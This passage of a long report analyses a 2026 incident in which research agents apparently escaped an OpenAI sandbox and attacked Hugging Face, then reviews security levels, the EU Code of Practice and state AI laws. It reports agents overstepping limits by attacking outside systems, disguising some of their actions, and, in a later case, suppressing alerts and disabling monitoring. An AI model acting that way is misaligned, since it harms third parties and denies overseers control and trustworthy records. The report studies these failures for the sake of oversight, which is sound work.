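Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI reports that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

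The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring program. Hugging Face thought they were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. The agents believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained those answers, and would disqualify them for cheating.

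As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking anyone. Because an agent can choose its target based on a false belief, a defender who lists the company's most valuable files may fail to predict where the agent will go.

The review has serious limits. The researchers had too many long transcripts to read, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of what it did, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. It isn't clear whether the two statements refer to the same records.

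OpenAI also set the dates the review covered and could remove any non-public information. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The researchers admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside reviewers affected some editing and redaction decisions.

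A reader commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. METR has since asked for something similar. It wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

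Outsiders therefore have fairly good evidence about what the agents did and why. They still depend mostly on OpenAI for information about its alarms and decisions, because the review didn't cover how the company responded or whether its repairs would work.

### JFrog's patches

In Artifactory 7.161, JFrog fixed the flaws that OpenAI had reported. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the release lists eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. OpenAI ran its own Artifactory server, so it had to install the new version itself.

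JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repairs is now the most important factor in security. It says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event", but doesn't say which event that was. If it means the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI finished patching at about the time the agents escaped again.

Fast patching helps protect other customers from flaws that agents have already found, but it does much less against an intruder who can find another flaw in the same product within two days. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, which protects against undiscovered flaws as well as those JFrog has patched.

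### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster. It is also preventing jobs from changing their own network limits. In July, a single shared service gave agents a way around the limits, which is an example of the common-cause failures described earlier.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write down before they act, to cover training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alarms page somebody at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the test went on because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it.

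If the new rule had applied to the alarm at 12:03 on 19 July, staff should have paused the test by about 13:03. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, about 100 minutes later. In August OpenAI was still building tools to stop every test of a given kind at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. It was also adding decoys and moving towards having AI agents attack its own systems continuously.

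OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. This claim is untested. The METR and Redwood researchers didn't examine it, and OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the monitoring would have raised. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying this attack, and detectors often do worse on unfamiliar attacks, as Canale's did in the simulation described earlier. A fair test would run the monitoring on complete records from that period, including harmless runs, and then on a new attack by testers who hadn't contributed to its rules.

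Paging staff a day earlier might not have been enough, since the alarm of 27 June had already given OpenAI about two weeks' warning. Some evidence suggests that slow responses remain a problem. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes California's allegations about another agent, which left its sandbox on 20 September. The state says OpenAI detected the activity within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours. If that is correct, OpenAI responded faster than in July but missed its own target.

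Monitoring can also fail. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Anyone who claims that monitoring would have caught the July agents is assuming that those agents couldn't have done the same.

### New capability or ordinary errors

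People who have studied the attack disagree about whether it succeeded mainly because the agents had new abilities or because the two companies had made ordinary mistakes.

The agents' abilities mattered most at the mirror, where they found several zero-days in a widely used commercial product and got past a rebuilt server within two days. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Planned Obsolescence, the blog of Ajeya Cotra, one of the three reviewers, calls the attack a major warning shot.

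The agents were more dangerous because there were many of them and they cooperated. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness, the chance that at least one of 700 agents working independently would find it would be about 50 per cent (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰). The agents also shared what they found, so each could quickly use the others' discoveries.

However, JFrog says the whole chain of events took three million GPU hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million, well above the $1 million that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate's operation. Much of that time presumably went on the test itself, so a deliberate attack might cost far less.

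Ordinary mistakes were just as easy to find. OpenAI gave many jobs the same credential and left a publicly known flaw unfixed on one machine. Hugging Face gave a shared account too many rights and kept a signing key where a compromised program could read it. Users of both Hugging Face and another service had exposed their credentials on the internet. noze considers the shared account more important than any of the zero-days. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents used existing methods with new speed and autonomy.

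In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had released the experimental model, although OpenAI says it was for internal research only. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public.

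OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has tested the allegations. Incidents at other developers support its point that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that OpenAI's decisions in June and July were reasonable.

The test conditions also mattered. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. These preliminary results suggest that OpenAI could reduce the danger considerably by giving agents clearer limits, perhaps without losing much of what it wants to measure.

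The agents' new capabilities best explain their escape, while ordinary errors explain most of how far they got and how long they stayed. Less capable agents would probably not have escaped through the rebuilt mirror. With tighter permissions at Hugging Face, the agents could still have run code on the workers that process datasets, but they would have needed another weakness to take over whole clusters. If OpenAI hadn't resumed testing on 7 July, the attack that weekend would not have happened, however capable the agents were.

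Any large network has some excessive permissions and forgotten credentials, and many remain for years because no intruder has the patience to find them. Hugging Face concludes in its technical timeline, as quoted by noze, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A developer can't remove all of those weaknesses before its next test, but it can decide in advance which alarms will stop the test. OpenAI's staff had grounds to stop their test on 27 June, two weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face's production systems.

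## What laws and security standards require of AI developers

After the July attack, OpenAI set itself a deadline for deciding whether an alarm should stop a test. External rules are less specific about how to respond to an alarm. Most list the defences a developer should have and let the developer judge whether they are good enough.

### RAND's measures for testing and monitoring

RAND's 2024 report defines SL1 to SL5 and lists the minimum measures that RAND thinks each level needs. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

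| Level | Testing | Monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Internal reviews | A log of access to sensitive files; commercial security products | Basic ability to handle an incident |
| SL2 | Compulsory outside reviews; a bug bounty | Logs of all sensitive actions; tracking of copies of the weights | Plans and money for a rapid response; qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing; red teaming by an elite outside team that can see designs and code | People and software watching for unusual use of the weights; decoys; frequent searches for intruders | Staff with experience of highly capable, persistent attackers |
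| SL4 | Repeated attempts to steal the weights, by hand and automatically | Logs protected by hardware; delays that allow time for review | Staff who can find zero-days and have the authority to put security first |
| SL5 | An active search for zero-days and other crucial flaws | Supervised access for everyone | Security comes before keeping a service running |

The biggest change comes at SL3, where the developer must assume that attackers already have a zero-day or an insider's access. Testers at this level therefore also act as insiders, as they do in an assumed-breach test.

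RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, but a developer can count its layers much more easily than it can show that they are independent. In the earlier example, where the layers share a login service, going from two layers to eight would reduce the total risk only from 5.95 to 5 per cent.

These levels are not binding. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme, so a developer that claims to have reached SL3 is relying on its own assessment. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about some of the most important measures. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to perhaps a few dozen, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They were similarly divided over limits on outgoing data, but agreed much more on the value of sound basic infrastructure and confidential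 computing.

### Research secrets and the effort to reach SL5

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a separate five-level scale for research secrets. A developer could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its training methods if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

The scale's main principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only part of the secret. The first two levels require little beyond good ordinary practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme against insider threats and a segmented network. At the top two levels, researchers might work in isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, go through government-style vetting, and accept limits on their travel and communication.

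Intrusion detection can do only part of this job because a SIEM would receive no record of some attacks, such as drawing a researcher into a careless conversation. The experts in the study thought that even amateurs had a good chance of success with methods that exploit people.

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) describes the SL5 Task Force, which she leads with Phil Reiner of the think tank IST. The group has about 40 members from across the industry and aims to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, or by about 2028.

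In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun some SL4 work, and that others were well behind. This is one person's impression, but few other public estimates exist. She didn't know whether a developer could keep serving customers at SL5 or would have to close the model off altogether.

### The security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice

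The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties, including cybersecurity, on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act covers cybersecurity only briefly, so the EU published a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. The code's security provisions are in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

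Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show the regulator some other way that it complies with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter matters only to a few companies.

Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outsiders, whom the Code describes as roughly ten experienced people with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. This description is very close to RAND's OC3, so the Code's minimum is roughly SL3. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", which could include foreign intelligence services, but each developer decides whether to expect them.

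The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, while RAND's 2024 attacker classes did not clearly include them. Developers must protect against a model that copies its own weights or sabotages its own training. To prevent the copying, the Code suggests a sandbox, "such as virtual machines and code execution isolation". OpenAI could have argued that the containers it used until July 2026 met this description.

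An appendix sets out how developers should check that their defences work and notice an intruder:

- regular security reviews by independent outsiders, if the developer's own expertise is inadequate;
- frequent red teaming of network and physical access;
- bug bounties for systems that the public can reach;
- periodic tests of employees' integrity;
- a secure channel through which outsiders can report flaws;
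- intrusion detection or similar software on all networks and devices;
- a security team that watches the alarms and responds in a "timely and effective manner".

Developers have considerable room to interpret this list. The Code calls for outside reviews, red teaming and bug bounties only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", so a company confident in its own experts may conclude that it doesn't need an outside review. The Code also sets no maximum interval between red team exercises. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, as long as it explains why.

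The intrusion detection requirement is firmer because it covers every network and device. But on 27 June, OpenAI's detection worked and its staff let the test continue. The Code would help with such a failure only if a regulator decided the response was not timely or effective.

These security commitments also stop applying to a model once anyone can download a more capable one. If downloadable models are only four to seven months behind in hacking ability, as AISI estimates, some models could lose this protection within a year. A thief has less reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But an old model's servers may still give an intruder a way into systems that hold a newer one, so a sensible developer would keep protecting those servers.

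### Reports to the regulator

A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, with a possible delay of up to 15 working days. The report describes the Security Goal and the defences, and compares them with relevant guidance, such as RAND's. It must also include any reports by outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove details that might weaken its security or reveal commercial secrets.

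A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so under this rule it had until 25 July to report the attack. According to Commission officials quoted in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, OpenAI told them before it announced the incident on 21 July. It therefore met the deadline, although the attack had begun nine days before OpenAI knew about it. Because the deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware of an incident, developers that take longer to detect an attack still get the same amount of time to report it.

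Earlier reporting might have done more good. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that somebody had taken over the company's package mirror, which they already knew agents had been misusing. If that counted as a serious breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. It may not have counted, because the harm was still inside OpenAI's network.

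### The Commission's questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and first used it later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably too late, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

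The Commission sent two sets of requests, which some later accounts treat as one. It sent questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies, and questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' security recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission didn't name the companies at first. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

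A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine, Euractiv reports. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself, order changes or, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This limits how much a reporting duty can help, because companies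 can't report incidents that nobody has detected.

The Commission may also face a legal obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary by Zhang Ying, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the attacking.

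Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the Code's security commitments do too, but a voluntary code can't widen the law's definitions. The exclusion protects OpenAI less if the version of GPT-5.6 Sol involved in the attack was already on the market. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, the EU's strictest security rules may not apply to models that developers test with their safeguards off.

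### State laws, federal guidance and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no minimum standard for this protection, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

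SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's Code would require developers to report a theft that injured no one, but this part of California's law would not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, explicitly covers a model's development as well as its release, according to Huxiu. Zhang argues that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment, and that states influence earlier stages indirectly, through assessments of a model's internal use and annual outside audits. Such an audit would give an outside auditor a reason to examine a research sandbox if the sandbox fell within the audit's scope.

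At the federal level, NIST's guidance on securing AI is voluntary. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft that adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI, with advice on protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST doesn't check whether developers follow it. Its documents can still become requirements when others adopt them. For example, RAND's measures for SL3 include NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information.

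In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. They committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. The auditor would be its most useful part for security, but how useful depends on what the auditor may examine and who can read the findings.

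### What an outsider can check

On some points, developers' own promises are more specific than the laws. Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to its weights, and OpenAI has two 30-minute limits for responding to an alarm. The Code calls for a timely response to alarms but sets no time limit.

Outsiders can check some of what developers say. They can read the terms of OpenAI's bug bounty and see in JFrog's release notes that OpenAI reported flaws in Artifactory. They can also compare OpenAI's account of the July attack with Hugging Face's timeline, which is a strong check because Hugging Face was the victim and had its own records. But they can't see whether Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is low enough to stop a theft, or whether OpenAI's staff pause a test on time.

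Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also share information about threats and vulnerabilities through a private channel described in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, the industry-supported body that operates the channel. One developer can learn through it of an attack on another, but the public cannot use it to judge either company's defences.

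Meserole told Congress that new AI capabilities don't require new security practices, and that established ones such as penetration testing, access controls and continuous monitoring remain important. The July attack largely supports his view, since tighter permissions and pausing the test would have prevented most of the damage. His argument is weaker for state attackers, because RAND concluded in 2024 that standard methods and off-the-shelf products couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

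### Whether to publish audit results

NIST warns that test reports could show attackers where to begin, and a detailed audit could do the same. At SL4, RAND wants developers to treat the details of how they protect model weights as sensitive. Companies may also tell regulators less if they fear that their answers will become public. Meserole asks for clear rules on when information that companies volunteer to the government could be disclosed.

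These are good reasons to withhold the testers' route, the names of vulnerable programs and any unfixed flaw. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a short summary like the ECB's attestation, even if it also included the testers' successes and the blue team's detection times. A poor result might attract some attackers, but the developer could publish it after the testers had confirmed the repairs. A capable intruder would learn little from reading that testers reached a decoy in March by a route that has since been closed.

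When publication is voluntary, a developer can choose which audits to release. Suppose an attack path exists and each independent audit has a 40 per cent chance of finding it. If the developer commissions three audits, the chance that at least one misses the path is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. The developer could then publish only that report, which would mislead readers even if the audit was honest. A useful rule would therefore require developers to register each audit before it starts and publish a short result whatever the outcome.

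Under the EU's arrangement, the regulator gets a full report and everyone else gets a summary. This is a reasonable compromise in principle, but it depends on the regulator being able to judge the reports. The AI Office added 38 staff in the summer of 2026, but they cover the whole AI Act, not only security. Holding every leading developer's full security report would also make the office an attractive target for attackers, so its own systems need protection that matches that risk.

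Under the Code, an independent outsider must have no financial dependence on the developer, but most security firms are hired by the companies they test. The Code doesn't specify how much income from one customer amounts to dependence. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the firm that audits a developer and charging the developer for the work.

### State-proof security and research speed

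Publishing results is a small burden for a developer compared with rebuilding its research around SL5. Thiergart nevertheless favours preparing for SL5 because a stolen model could help a rival state and the thieves could remove its safeguards. She also argues that security would still matter if China caught up, since states would then have more reason to sabotage each other's models. If AI systems were by then doing much of the research, even a few lost weeks might be hard to make up.

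Compartmentalisation slows research because researchers work faster when they can share ideas freely. Thiergart herself thinks that compartmentalisation as strict as the US government's would reduce productivity too much, and that security clearances take too long for an industry that employs many foreign researchers. Her view conflicts with that of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who treat compartmentalisation as the main way to protect research secrets.

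As a rough calculation, suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and a theft would wipe out that lead. Security that slows research by 10 per cent delays progress by 1.2 months a year. Considering lead time alone, it is worthwhile only if it reduces the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 1.2 / 6, or 20 percentage points. If it slows research by 30 per cent, it has to reduce the chance by at least 60 points, which few measures could do.

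These numbers are invented and reflect only the developer's own interests. A stolen model could also harm people outside the company, so a developer that considers only its own lead will spend too little on security. This is the strongest argument for governments to require more security or help pay for it. Thiergart suggests rewarding developers that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

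Protecting weights also interferes less with collaboration than protecting ideas does. Many researchers may need to run experiments on a finished model, but few need to copy it. RAND recommends giving them a restricted interface that doesn't release the weights, which would protect them while letting colleagues work together. A developer could start with that interface and strictly compartmentalise only the few training methods whose loss would do the most damage. It would be less protected against state spies, but its researchers could still talk to one another.
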